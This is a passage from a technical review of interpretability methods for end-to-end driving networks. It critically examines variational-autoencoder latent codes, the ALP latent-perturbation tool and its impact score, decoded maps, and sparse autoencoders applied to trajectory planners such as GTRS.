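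The theorem covers only the exact posterior, and Wang, Blei and Cunningham acknowledge that an encoder's approximation can collapse even when the exact posterior does not. To address collapse, they design a decoder that always produces different outputs for different codes. On a set of clothing images, this raised the share of active latent variables from 0.1 in a standard VAE to 1.0, but it required more computation. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) instead add a loss term, which does not restrict the decoder's design.

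Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, worked out that a VAE's whole code collapses when the variance of the pixel noise implied by its loss exceeds the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. The higher this noise variance, the less each pixel error counts relative to the KL term. In a test on synthetic data whose largest variance was 1, all four latent variables switched off once the noise variance reached 1.

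### Steering as one of 25 latent variables

Some of the researchers behind the VAE of Bairouk and colleagues had worked on an earlier one for driving. In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) compressed 66-by-200-pixel images into 25 latent variables and trained one of them to equal the curvature of the driver's path. They chose 25 after trying codes of 15 to 400 variables. For data, they recorded about four hours of driving around Boston and used only the parts where the car was stable in its lane.

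Amini and colleagues changed one variable at a time and decoded the results to find out what each variable stood for. Some variables altered the lane markings, and others altered the surrounding vehicles or the weather, although the training data had no labels for any of these. The encoder's last layer outputs the steering variable alongside the other 24, so the steering command does not depend on their values. The network's layout therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that such pictures explain how the network derives its steering command. All 25 variables share the earlier layers, and the pictures do show what those layers extract from the road, but steering may use only some of it.

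Adding a decoder made steering somewhat less accurate. The steering loss on held-out data was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a nearly identical network trained only to steer. The researchers report a 14% increase, though these rounded figures give 16%, and say it corresponds to a mean error of 1.4 degrees at the steering wheel.

In return, the decoder provides a warning when the camera meets something new. For each frame, the system draws 20 codes from the encoder's distribution and decodes them all, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. It then computes

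D = average over pixels of |actual value − mean| / standard deviation,

and flags the frame if D exceeds the level that 95% of training frames stay below. A network trained on daytime driving flagged 97% of night frames and every frame from a malfunctioning camera.

These are good results on easy cases. D averages over the whole image, so a child stepping out from behind a van, which changes very few pixels, would affect it much less than nightfall, which changes almost all of them. The threshold also flags 5% of the training frames. At 30 frames a second, that is one or two false alarms every second on familiar roads, so a car would have to combine many frames before acting on the warning.

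Amini and colleagues also used the code to rebalance the training data. They counted how often each latent variable took each range of values, then kept each frame with a probability proportional to

1/(Q₁ + α) × 1/(Q₂ + α) × … × 1/(Q₂₅ + α),

where Qᵢ is the share of frames with a similar value of variable i. The constant α limits how strongly the method favours rare frames. Suppose one variable indicates snow, 10% of frames have it, and α is 0.1. Considering that variable alone, a snowy frame gets a weight of 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 and a clear one 1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1, so snow rises to 36% of the training mix. With half of the frames in each pass through the data, the network reached its lowest loss in about half as many steps as before. Neither this method nor the novelty warning requires anyone to know what a variable means.

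### Drawing a map instead of a photograph

When a decoded camera image is blurry, the viewer has to guess which parts the network registered as cars or drivable road. In *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka remove some of the guesswork by decoding the latent state into a top-down map. The map shows the drivable area, lane markings and planned route, with the car itself as a red box and other road users as green boxes.

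Their controller learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and receives rewards based on how well they work. It trained in CARLA, a driving simulator, in a town with about 6 km of roads and 100 other vehicles. At each time step, the system updates its latent state of 288 numbers from the previous state, the last action, and new images from the camera and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The controller chooses its action from this state. One decoder redraws the sensor images from the state, and another draws the map. The simulator supplies the correct map during training, but the system doesn't need it afterwards. Training on real roads would require people to label those maps or another system to produce them.

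The maps helped to diagnose crashes by showing errors that a heat map over the camera image could not have separated as clearly. In one collision at an intersection, the other vehicle was missing from the decoded map. It was also hardly visible in the sensor images, and Chen and colleagues suspect that their low resolution caused the error. In another collision, a vehicle had strayed partly into the car's lane, but the map showed it in its own lane. Almost all vehicles in the training data stayed in their lanes, so the researchers recommend collecting more varied data.

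Over 10,000 simulated frames, the decoded maps differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of high accuracy. But a car covering 32 of a map's 4,096 pixels could be missing entirely and add less than 0.008 to the average. A count of missed vehicles would be a better measure of safety. The map also contains only the categories its designers chose, so it would not show, for instance, whether the controller responds to brake lights.

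### A decodable front end for the 19-neuron controller

In the networks of Amini and Chen, a person can inspect the code but not the controller trained with it. Bairouk and colleagues' VAE-NCP combines a decodable code with the NCP, whose few neurons an engineer can plot. Its encoder turns a colour image of 78 by 200 pixels into 32 latent variables, which go both to the 19-neuron controller and to a decoder that mirrors the encoder. Unlike in Amini's network, the steering command depends on the variables that the decoder uses to reconstruct the image.

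The encoder, decoder and controller train together on the five hours of recordings from the original NCP study. Their combined loss is

L = 0.1 L_recon + 0.001 L_KL + 0.066 L_pred,

where L_recon is the squared pixel error summed over the image, L_KL is the KL term and L_pred is the squared steering error, with more weight on sharp bends. In use, the car needs only the encoder and the controller.

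The weights suggest how far the code is from collapse. They make a KL penalty of 2.25, the value for the informative variable in the earlier table, count as much as a reconstruction error of 0.0225. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the variable would offset that penalty by correcting a single pixel that was off by 0.15. In Li and colleagues' terms, the weights imply a noise variance of 0.005, which changes in overall brightness alone would easily exceed. Full collapse is therefore very unlikely if the researchers' software sums the pixel errors, as their formula does. If it averaged them instead, the variable would have to make the same correction across the whole image, and many variables could become inactive. Bairouk and colleagues do not report how many of the 32 variables stay active, although they built their tool for perturbing each one in turn partly because inactive variables are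 hard to spot.

### The claimed price of interpretability

All three controllers that Bairouk and colleagues tested had a higher average test error with the VAE than with the convolutional front end. They used the same tenfold procedure as the original study and took the convolutional figures from that study without retraining those networks.

| Controller | Test error, convolutional front end | Test error, VAE front end |
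|---|---|---|
| NCP, 19 neurons | 3.22 ± 3.92 | 4.67 ± 3.74 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 3.17 ± 3.85 | 4.70 ± 4.80 |
| LSTM, 19 units | 3.38 ± 4.48 | 6.75 ± 8.33 |

For the NCP, the increase is 45%. The plain convolutional network in the original study also had a lower average error (4.28) than VAE-NCP. The spreads are again too wide to rank the models reliably, but the error rose in every case, so the most likely cause is the VAE front end or the way it was trained.

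Bairouk and colleagues attribute the higher error to the model's focus on interpretability and describe an "inherent trade-off" between interpretability and accuracy. Their experiment can't establish that cause, because the new front end differs from the old one in several ways. It adds random noise to the code during training, is penalized through the KL term for the information the code carries, and has to reconstruct the whole image. The training settings may also differ. Bairouk and colleagues report a single learning rate of 0.0005, while Lechner and colleagues found by trial that the original NCP worked better when its convolutional layers learned at a twentieth of that rate. Training the same VAE-NCP with the reconstruction and KL weights set to zero would show how much of the extra error comes from making the code decodable.

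The reconstruction loss is a plausible cause, because it rewards getting large areas right whether or not they matter for steering. Suppose a distant lane marking covers 20 pixels and is 0.5 brighter than the road. Leaving it out adds 20 × 0.25 = 5 to the summed squared error, while getting the shade of 5,000 pixels of tarmac wrong by just 0.05 adds 12.5. With only 32 variables available, the reconstruction loss therefore favours encoding the tarmac first, and only the steering loss counteracts this. If this is what happened, the problem comes from reconstructing photographs, and a decoder that draws a map might avoid much of it.

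It is also unclear whether VAE-NCP is easier for engineers to understand than the original system, because Bairouk and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy but did not test engineers' understanding.

The higher error also doesn't show that VAE-NCP would drive worse, because VAE-NCP was tested only offline, and offline error was a poor guide to driving in the original study. Codes of this kind can support closed-loop driving, at least in simulation. *Vision-Based Autonomous Driving* (2020) trained a VAE, a recurrent network that predicts the next latent code, and a controller that uses these codes. In CARLA, this system appeared to complete a larger share of lane-keeping runs than existing approaches.

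### Decoders fitted after training

Predicting the next latent code is now its own research field. *HERMES++* (2026) defines a driving world model as a system with an encoder, a predictor that moves the latent state forward in time given an action, and a decoder that turns the predicted state back into an observation. Zeng and Dong (2026) survey dozens of such systems in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, including the work of Chen and Bairouk.

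Many recent planners use the predicted latents directly, without drawing an image while driving. Researchers can still train a decoder afterwards, with the rest of the network frozen, to turn those latents into pictures. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ForeDrive* for a planner that takes one front-camera image, predicts the latents for 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds ahead, and uses them to help choose a path. They trained the decoder on up to 20,000 scenes to reconstruct camera images from the frozen encoder's latents, then applied it to the predicted latents. The resulting images are coarse, but road layout, nearby vehicles and buildings are recognisable. Since the planner never uses the decoder, adding it does not reduce driving accuracy, which is further reason to doubt that the trade-off is inherent.

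ForeDrive loses the bottleneck. It represents an image of 256 by 512 pixels as 512 blocks of 768 numbers each, or 393,216 numbers in total, exactly as many as there are colour values in the image. A rough picture decoded from a code this large can show only a small part of the information available to the planner, so a pedestrian missing from the picture may well be present in the latents.

Blur is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers first measure how well the decoder redraws real frames it has not seen. *LePlanner* (2026), which presents a controller that plans in a 192-dimensional latent space, reports this measurement for two simulated tasks. In one, the decoder was nearly perfect, so the paper attributes faults in its pictures to the world model. In the other, where a pusher moves a T-shaped block, always guessing the average image gave only 3.7 times the decoder's error. The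 paper relies on those pictures to show roughly where the block is, but does not treat blur as evidence about the model. For ForeDrive's decoder, Wang, Gu and colleagues report a final training loss and four example scenes. These are enough to show that the latents retain the scene, but not to explain why an object is missing from a picture.

A sharper picture of the future would not necessarily make the planner better, either. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared several ways of training ForeDrive on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The version whose predictions best matched the latents of the real future frames (cosine similarity 0.843) scored 87.9. The final version matched them less well (0.759) but scored 89.9. This fits Zeng and Dong's warning that better visual fidelity does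 not always make closed-loop driving safer.

ForeDrive's predictions can be decoded into pictures of the next four seconds. The planner uses these predictions, but apparently not as a sequence of events. In a simplified version of the planner, shuffling the four predictions left the score at 89.4, while removing them lowered it to 88.0. A viewer who sees the pictures in order could easily assume that the planner follows them from start to finish.

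## Automated perturbation of each latent variable

Bairouk and colleagues wrote a program called automatic latent perturbation (ALP) to find out what the 32 latent variables of their VAE-NCP represent. It shifts each variable up and down, identifies the part of the scene where the picture changes most, and measures how much the steering command changes. If it works, an engineer can learn which variables track the road edge, and which of those affect steering, without looking through hundreds of pictures.

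### Latent traversal by hand

The manual method is latent traversal. A researcher encodes an image, moves one variable through a series of values while holding the others fixed, decodes each result, and looks for what changes across the row of pictures. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show a row from a network trained on faces in which changing one variable turns the head. For their driving network, Amini and colleagues show rows for six of the 25 variables, which they labelled after looking at the pictures. Readers can't tell whether the other 19 were as easy to name.

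Many rows are harder to interpret than these. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) applies traversal to a robot arm that handles a cube. One variable slides the cube sideways, but another makes it jump straight from the table into the gripper. In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025), some variables changed nothing meaningful in the picture, and two variables could encode the same factor.

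The work also grows with the size of the code. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) displayed seven values of each variable for five starting images. At that rate, 32 variables would need 1,120 pictures. The researchers also asked people who had worked with codes for handwritten digits whether they agreed with the statement "I understood what many of the dimensions meant." For the most readable kind of code, average agreement was 3.6 out of 5 with five variables and 2.4 with ten, although only five people saw each size. The researchers suspect that a code of 100 variables may exceed working memory.

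Even with few variables, people can use rows of pictures without understanding them. In one task, participants looked at example pictures and judged whether a variable was low, medium or high. Their scores did not clearly differ between a code built from the true factors and a badly tangled one, because they could match pictures by eye. When participants had to use sliders to rebuild a target picture of a simple shape, they succeeded 75% of the time with the true factors and 15% with the tangled code.

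Bairouk and colleagues automate the procedure because inspecting many variables by hand is inefficient and because variables that carry no information are hard to spot.

### ALP line by line

ALP analyses one image at a time:

1. The encoder turns the image into latent variables z and a standard deviation σ for each of them.
2. The decoder draws one picture with variable j raised by 2σ and another with it lowered by 2σ. All other variables keep their values.
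3. ALP subtracts the "lowered" picture from the "raised" one.
4. It divides the difference by its largest value, so that the strongest change becomes 1.
5. It keeps the pixels above the 90th percentile, which is the top tenth.
6. It groups kept pixels that touch each other into connected regions.
7. DeepLabV3+, a segmentation model that assigns each pixel a class such as "road" or "car", supplies the labels. ALP finds the most common class in each region and adds one to that class's count.
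8. ALP repeats steps 2 to 7 for the next variable, and finally returns the difference images and the class counts.

The camera images measure 78 by 200 pixels, or 15,600 pixels, so step 5 keeps about 1,560. Suppose these form one region of 1,200 pixels along the road and three regions of 120 pixels each on parked cars. Step 7 then counts three for "car" and one for "road", although most of the kept pixels show road. The paper's main text describes a different rule, which reports the classes with the most pixels and would give "road". Counting pixels is better because counting regions ignores their size.

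### The impact score

A variable can change the picture without affecting the steering. To measure its effect on steering, ALP also passes the raised, lowered and unchanged codes to the 19-neuron controller. If the three outputs are y₊, y₋ and y₀, the impact score of variable j is the mean of their pairwise differences:

I = (|y₋ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₋|) / 3.

Suppose the controller outputs 0.7 for the lowered code, 1.0 for the unchanged one and 1.6 for the raised one. The pairwise differences are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the score is 1.8/3 = 0.6.

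Bairouk and colleagues describe the score as comprehensive because it combines all three differences, but it depends only on the largest and smallest outputs. Sort the outputs so that a ≤ b ≤ c. The differences are then b − a, c − b and c − a. The first two add up to c − a, so the total is 2(c − a) and

I = ⅔ (c − a).

In the example, two thirds of 0.9 is again 0.6.

Because the middle output cancels out, the score doesn't show how the steering responds. If the unchanged output had been 0.7 and the lowered one 1.0, the score would still be 0.6, even though raising and lowering the variable would both increase the output instead of moving it in opposite directions as in the original example. The score also doesn't show whether a higher value turns the car left or right. ALP could fix both problems by reporting y₊ − y₀ and y₋ − y₀ with their signs, since it already computes these outputs.

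### Road edges, vehicles and variable 2

In the examples Bairouk and colleagues show, different variables affect different parts of the scene, such as road edges or the outlines of vehicles. The researchers also shifted every variable in a sample of 1,000 images and found that the resulting steering errors varied widely.

They then compared impact scores on the tenth of frames with the largest errors in predicted steering and the tenth with the smallest. The scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 in the first group and from 0 to 0.5 in the second. Variable 2 stood out because its scores varied greatly in the first group and much less in the second. A score of 2.5 means the output moved over a range of 3.75. The paper gives no units, but the average squared test error of 4.67 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.2, so a range of 3.75 is large if both figures use the same scale.

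Bairouk and colleagues suggest that variable 2 may capture critical features, such as unexpected conditions or moving obstacles, that force the controller to adapt. This is possible, but the recordings excluded crossings, lane changes and congestion, so they probably contain few obstacles that required steering. The discussion also doesn't connect variable 2 to any label from the first half of the tool, which would have been the obvious way to check this interpretation.

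The gap between the worst and best frames has at least three other possible explanations. One is that the shifts may be larger on the worst frames. ALP moves each variable by twice its σ for that image, so a larger σ on difficult frames would move the steering further even if the controller relied on the variable no more than usual. Amini and colleagues found such a pattern in their network, where the average uncertainty was 18 times as high for the worst steering predictions (0.017) as for the best (0.00093). They model uncertainty as a variance, so σ would differ by a factor of about four, close to the fivefold gap between the highest impact scores in the two groups. This evidence comes from a different network, but Bairouk and colleagues could test the explanation on theirs by using the same shift for every frame.

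Road curvature could also produce the gap. Amini and colleagues found that uncertainty was higher in sharper turns, perhaps because less of the road ahead is visible. Comparing frames with similar curvature would show how much of the gap remains.

Finally, the encoder's random noise may explain part of the link between impact and error. As the equations are written, the controller receives z, which includes this noise, instead of the mean μ. On frames where small changes to the latent code change the steering a lot, the noise also changes the steering, which tends to increase the error. Using μ for both the prediction and ALP's starting point would remove this effect and make ALP give the same result each time it analyses an image.

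Bairouk and colleagues propose using the impact score to choose difficult frames for further labelling and training. That could work whichever explanation is right, since computing the score doesn't require the driver's command. But σ takes less computation and might identify much the same frames, so the score would have to do better than σ to justify the extra work.

### A shift that shrinks for informative variables

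The most serious flaw in ALP is that it uses the encoder's σ to set the shift. Because of the KL term, σ is close to 1 for unused variables and small for informative ones, a split that Rolínek and colleagues call the polarized regime. ALP therefore shifts the most informative variables least and the unused ones most.

The loss weights of Bairouk and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Let s² be the squared change in pixel values, summed over the image, when a variable moves by one unit. If the decoder is roughly linear over small shifts, as Rolínek and colleagues assume in their analysis, noise of size σ adds 0.1σ²s² to the reconstruction part of the loss. The part of the KL term that depends on σ is 0.0005(σ² − ln σ²). The total is smallest when

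σ² = 1 / (1 + 200s²).

The table applies this formula to four variables, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The third column gives the distance between the raised and lowered values, and the last column gives the strength of the difference image that ALP would analyse.

| Effect of one unit on the picture, s² | σ | Distance between the two values, 4σ | Summed squared difference, 16σ²s² |
|---|---|---|---|
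| 0 (unused) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.080 |
| 500 | 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.080 |

Measured by squared difference, one unit of the last variable changes the picture 10,000 times as much as one unit of the second, but their difference images are almost equally strong, and both are very faint. A summed squared difference of 0.080, spread evenly over the image's 46,800 colour values, is a difference of about 0.0013 per value, or a third of one brightness level on an ordinary screen. The calculation ignores the steering loss, which would shrink σ further for variables that affect steering. If the software averages the pixel errors instead of summing them as the paper's formula does, the differences would be stronger, and σ would make them similar in strength only among variables with much larger effects.

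The same problem affects the impact score. Suppose one variable has a σ of 0.05 and changes the steering output by 2 per unit, while another has a σ of 0.5 and changes it by 0.5 per unit. ALP moves the first over a total distance of 0.2 and the second over 2, so their steering ranges are 0.4 and 1.0, and their impact scores are 0.27 and 0.67. The second variable therefore looks more important, even though the first would change the output by 8 and the second by only 2 if both moved from −2 to 2, which covers about 95% of the prior.

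*Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) describes mixed variables, which are active for some inputs and unused for others. A variable that encodes a parked van might have a small σ when a van is present and a σ near 1 on an empty road. ALP would then shift it by very different amounts in the two scenes, so the scores would not be comparable.

A shift of 2σ does show how much the steering could change within the encoder's margin of error for that image, and it is less likely than a large shift to produce a combination of values that no real road would give. But to measure how much the controller depends on a variable, the shift should reflect how much that variable changes during driving. Ross and colleagues, for example, set most of their slider ranges to each variable's minimum and maximum in held-out data. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence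 in Text to Image Models* uses 1.5 times the minimum and maximum over 128 images, because some variables varied much less than the prior would suggest. For a driving network, moving each variable to its 5th and 95th percentiles would limit the influence of outliers. Engineers could report this result alongside the one for 2σ.

### Labels for changes that barely exist

Step 5 always keeps a tenth of the pixels, however small the changes are. If an unused variable alters no pixel by more than a millionth, ALP still selects the 1,560 pixels with the largest values and labels them. Dividing by the maximum in step 4 makes this worse by removing the only indication of how small the changes were. The tool therefore cannot reliably identify uninformative variables, which was one of the two reasons for building it.

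A simple check before step 2 would catch most of them. Under a widely used rule, a variable counts as active if the variance of its mean μ across the dataset is above 0.01. Clapham and colleagues compared this rule with one based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable μ is, and found that the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of variables across 180 trained models. The exact threshold hardly matters, since the values for used and unused variables are usually far apart. The paper also estimates a noise floor for its own measure by applying that measure 5,000 times to variables known to carry no information and taking the 95th percentile of the results. ALP could similarly record how much the picture changes for collapsed variables, and label another variable only if its effect is clearly larger.

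A variable that appears unused in this check may still contain information about the image. Clapham and colleagues found that the means of collapsed variables can contain such information, including the image's class, at a very small scale.

Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a similar tool, *LatentExplainer*, that can leave a variable unlabelled. It moves each variable from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5, feeds the decoded images to a multimodal language model, and collects several one-sentence descriptions of the pattern. If the descriptions differ too much, the tool returns "No clear explanation". Zhu and colleagues chose the cut-off by comparing it with human judgements, counting a variable as explainable if at least two of three annotators saw a clear pattern. They tested the tool on images such as faces and simple shapes, not on driving. Consistent descriptions can still be wrong, but ALP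 would benefit from an option to give no label.

ALP also misses areas that get darker when a variable is raised. The difference between the pictures is positive where raising the variable brightens the picture and negative where it darkens it, and step 5 keeps only the highest values. Suppose that raising a variable adds a dark car, lowering the pixels there by 0.30, and also brightens the sky by 0.02. ALP keeps pixels from the sky and ignores the car. If the network had happened to learn the same variable with its sign reversed, ALP would have found the car. Taking the absolute value of the difference before step 4 fixes this and requires changing only one word of the code.

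The segmentation model causes a problem that is harder to fix. The paper does not specify whether DeepLabV3+ labels the camera image or a decoded one. If it labels the camera image, a variable that adds a van to an empty lane gets the label "road", because the camera image shows only road there. Labelling each decoded image separately, with the variable raised and then lowered, would reveal the van if the images are sharp enough for the segmentation model to recognise it.

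Even then, the labels can only name types of object. Amini and colleagues found a variable that changed the weather, which affects most of the image and is not an object. Other variables might encode the road's curvature or the car's position in its lane, and for these "road" would be correct but almost useless. Motzkus and Bernhard object that saliency maps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent, and the same objection applies to ALP's labels. An engineer who wants to know what a variable represents still has to look at the decoded pictures, which contain more information than the labels.

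### The controller's missing memory

In the equations for the impact score, the steering output depends only on the current code. But the controller is recurrent, so its output also depends on the state of its 19 neurons, which reflects earlier frames. The paper does not specify what state the neurons are in when ALP measures their response, or whether the shift lasts for one frame or several.

The duration of the shift and the starting state of the neurons can both change the score considerably. At 30 frames a second, a neuron with an effective time constant of 0.2 seconds moves about 15% of the way to its new value if the shift lasts for one frame, and about 93% if it lasts for 16 frames, the length of a training sequence. The longer shift therefore has about six times the effect. The starting state matters because a liquid neuron reacts faster when its input is strong. Resetting all the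 neurons to zero before each measurement would test the controller in a state that rarely occurs on the road.

Researchers could fix this by running the controller on the real preceding frames, saving its state, and starting the raised, lowered and unchanged versions from that same state. They could then report one score for a single-frame shift and another for a shift held over half a second. This takes more computing time but no retraining.

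### Testing the tool on a known answer

Even with better shifts and labels, it would still be unclear whether ALP's explanations are correct. Bairouk and colleagues don't report testing it on a network with a known flaw or studying whether the tool helps people understand the system better.

*GridVQA-X* (2026) is a framework for testing explanations of models that answer questions about images. It is based on the principle that researchers must know how a model reaches its answer before they can judge an explanation. A driving version could follow the experiment by Safaei and colleagues, who trained a steering network to rely on a patch in the corner of the image. Researchers would train a VAE-NCP on images with such a patch and check whether ALP gives its highest impact score to a variable that changes the patch. They would have to compare locations instead of labels, because DeepLabV3+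 has no class for an artificial patch.

ALP might even do better than a heat map on this test. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in the training images of an animal classifier and applied GradCAM to a test image that the classifier got wrong. The heat map could not reveal the patch, because that image did not contain it. A decoder can draw things that are not in the camera image, so raising the right variable might make the patch appear on an ordinary road. The shift would have to be large enough, which is another reason not to base it on σ.

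A test with people could follow the design of *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a network to distinguish two kinds of cartoon animal and measured which attributes, such as leg position or colour, affected its answers. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant. One group saw rows of pictures made by gradually changing the network's internal code, much as in a latent traversal. Another saw only a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the network's output.

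The study recruited 240 people and kept 192 valid responses, including those of a third group that used a different method. People who saw the rows answered 84.5% of questions correctly, and those who saw the simple grid answered 80.8% correctly, which is not a significant difference. The rows helped people notice that colour mattered (82% against 59%), but made them worse at recognising that the background did not (79% against 96%). The background had changed very slightly along the rows, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this concluded that it was relevant.

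ALP seems likely to cause more mistakes of this kind, because step 4 stretches even the faintest difference to full strength. Showing every difference image on the same brightness scale would reduce this risk. A fair study would ask engineers which features the controller uses, and compare their answers when using ALP with their answers when using a plain grid of road images sorted by steering command. The study need not be expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimate that testing one method against their baseline would cost about £1,400, although driving engineers would probably charge more than the online participants in their study.

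## The case for analysing large driving models after training

Engineers have to build a 19-neuron controller or a decodable latent code into a network before training starts, so neither helps them find out why a large planner they have already trained chose the wrong path. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, object that changing a network's design to make it interpretable means retraining it, so the method can't be used on existing networks. They prefer post-hoc analysis, which studies a trained model's activations without changing the model.

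One reason to analyse large driving models after training is that companies such as Wayve already run end-to-end models on public streets, as Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Another is that research planners have grown too large for an engineer to plot neuron by neuron. GTRS, which Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) present in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, scores 8,192 paths from a fixed list and 100 more that it generates for the scene. The version that won the NAVSIM v2 driving challenge combined six such scorers.

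Analysing a planner after training also doesn't affect how well it drives, whereas the VAE front end of Bairouk and colleagues came with a 45% higher test error. However, nobody designed the planner's activations to be readable. Researchers have to work out what they mean, usually with the help of a second network, and may end up describing that network instead of the planner.

### Superposition

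A planner has to represent many things, such as red lights, kerbs and cyclists, most of which are absent from any given scene. If a layer has fewer activations than there are things to represent, training can still fit them in by giving each one its own direction in activation space, which researchers call superposition. A single activation then contributes to several directions, so it responds to several unrelated things.

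Suppose a layer has two numbers but has to represent three things: a car ahead, a red light and a left bend. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the car, (−0.5, 0.87) for the light and (−0.5, −0.87) for the bend. The first number is then negative for both the light and the bend, so an engineer who plots it alone can't tell them apart. An engineer who plots both numbers can, provided that only one of the three things is in the scene.

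### The top-k sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover such directions. It takes an activation vector x with d numbers and computes a code z with m numbers, where m is normally larger than d. It then rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx)),

x̂ = Dz.

The matrix W gives each of the m features a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of at most k directions. Training adjusts W and D to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while the planner's weights stay frozen. Researchers usually add a loss term to revive dead features, which never activate.

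The table shows this for the toy layer, with three features, k = 2, and the three true directions as both the rows of W and the columns of D.

| Scene | x | Scores (car, light, bend) | z | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Red light, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| Both | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |

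When a thing occurs alone, the SAE recovers it exactly. When the car and the light occur together, the SAE identifies the right features but at half their true strength, because their directions partly cancel. Training can adjust W to reduce such errors, but the example shows why the method works best when few features are active at once.

The main SAEs in the two driving studies are smaller than the theory calls for. Gagvani and colleagues used 384 features for a layer of 384 numbers. Motzkus and Bernhard used 256 features, which is also the layer width they describe as ideal. An SAE of this size may find directions that are more readable than individual neurons, but it can't give every concept its own feature if the layer holds more concepts than numbers. Motzkus and Bernhard kept theirs small because their data include many frames from the same drives, and they feared a larger SAE would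 memorise particular drives.

### Speed as a direction

In driving research, some of these methods were first applied to a related task, forecasting where road users will go next. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) studies three forecasting networks that receive past positions, a map and traffic-light states, but no camera images. Taş and Wagner sorted recorded movements into classes such as high and low speed, and trained linear probes to identify the class from a network's activations. On a Waymo dataset, the speed probe was right 94.5% of the time.

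They then built control vectors. To make the one for speed, they subtracted the activations of slow road users from those of fast ones and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to the multiple. For example, a multiple of −50 cut the speed by roughly 50%.

This result is about the forecasting network, because that network produced the changed forecasts. The SAE played only a small part, which was to refine Taş and Wagner's control vectors beforehand. This raised the R² of a straight-line fit from 0.969 to 0.984. The method also depends on how cleanly the network separates the classes. On a second dataset, where the speed probe was only 75.3% accurate, the unrefined vector's R² fell to 0.275.

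The control vectors are not fully specific to the properties they are named after. The speed vector lies only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the vector that leads from pedestrians to vehicles. Taş and Wagner expected this, since all three lead towards faster motion. Refining the vectors with the SAE reduced these angles to 9.5 and 7.8 degrees. The SAE made the change in speed more uniform but did not separate speed from related properties.

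### An SAE in front of the scoring heads

Taş and Wagner suggested using such methods to validate the safety of end-to-end driving. Motzkus and Bernhard studied two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, which refines a set of proposed paths step by step. They applied the SAE to each candidate path's vector just before the scoring stage. That vector should contain everything the scoring stage uses, and because little of the network follows it, a feature's effect on the scores is easy to trace. GTRS is more convenient than iPad because it has a separate output, or head, for each part of the driving score.

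Motzkus and Bernhard trained several SAEs on GTRS and measured how well the planner drove when it received the reconstruction x̂ instead of x. The table shows the standard top-k versions. The fourth column gives the correlation between a quantity and the feature that follows it best, averaged over the car's speed, acceleration and route command.

| Features | k | Variance explained | Best correlation with the car's state | Driving score (0 to 1) |
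|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 (chosen) | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| No SAE | – | – | – | 0.524 |

They chose the version with 256 features partly because it represents the car's own state most clearly. This criterion is measurable, but speed, acceleration and the command are inputs to the planner, so an SAE can score well by preserving these inputs even if its other features represent nothing in the scene.

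All five SAEs explain more than 96% of the variance, yet the driving score in the last column differs by up to 0.134 between them with no features changed. The largest SAE even gives a higher score than the original planner. Differences of this size can evidently come from the SAE's reconstruction errors alone, so a similar change in score in a later experiment on these features may not be due to the features.

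### Four ways to label a feature

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. Motzkus and Bernhard use four methods to label them, the first of which finds the scenes that activate a feature most strongly. If these all show a van ahead, "van ahead" is a reasonable first guess. But this method ignores weaker activations. In the chosen SAE, up to 64 of the 256 features are active for any one path, so a typical feature is probably active in many scenes that nobody looks at.

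Clustering features that tend to activate together speeds up the work, because a researcher can label a whole group at once. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other traffic, and another to straight roads. Motzkus and Bernhard also found several features for a car ahead, which differed in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

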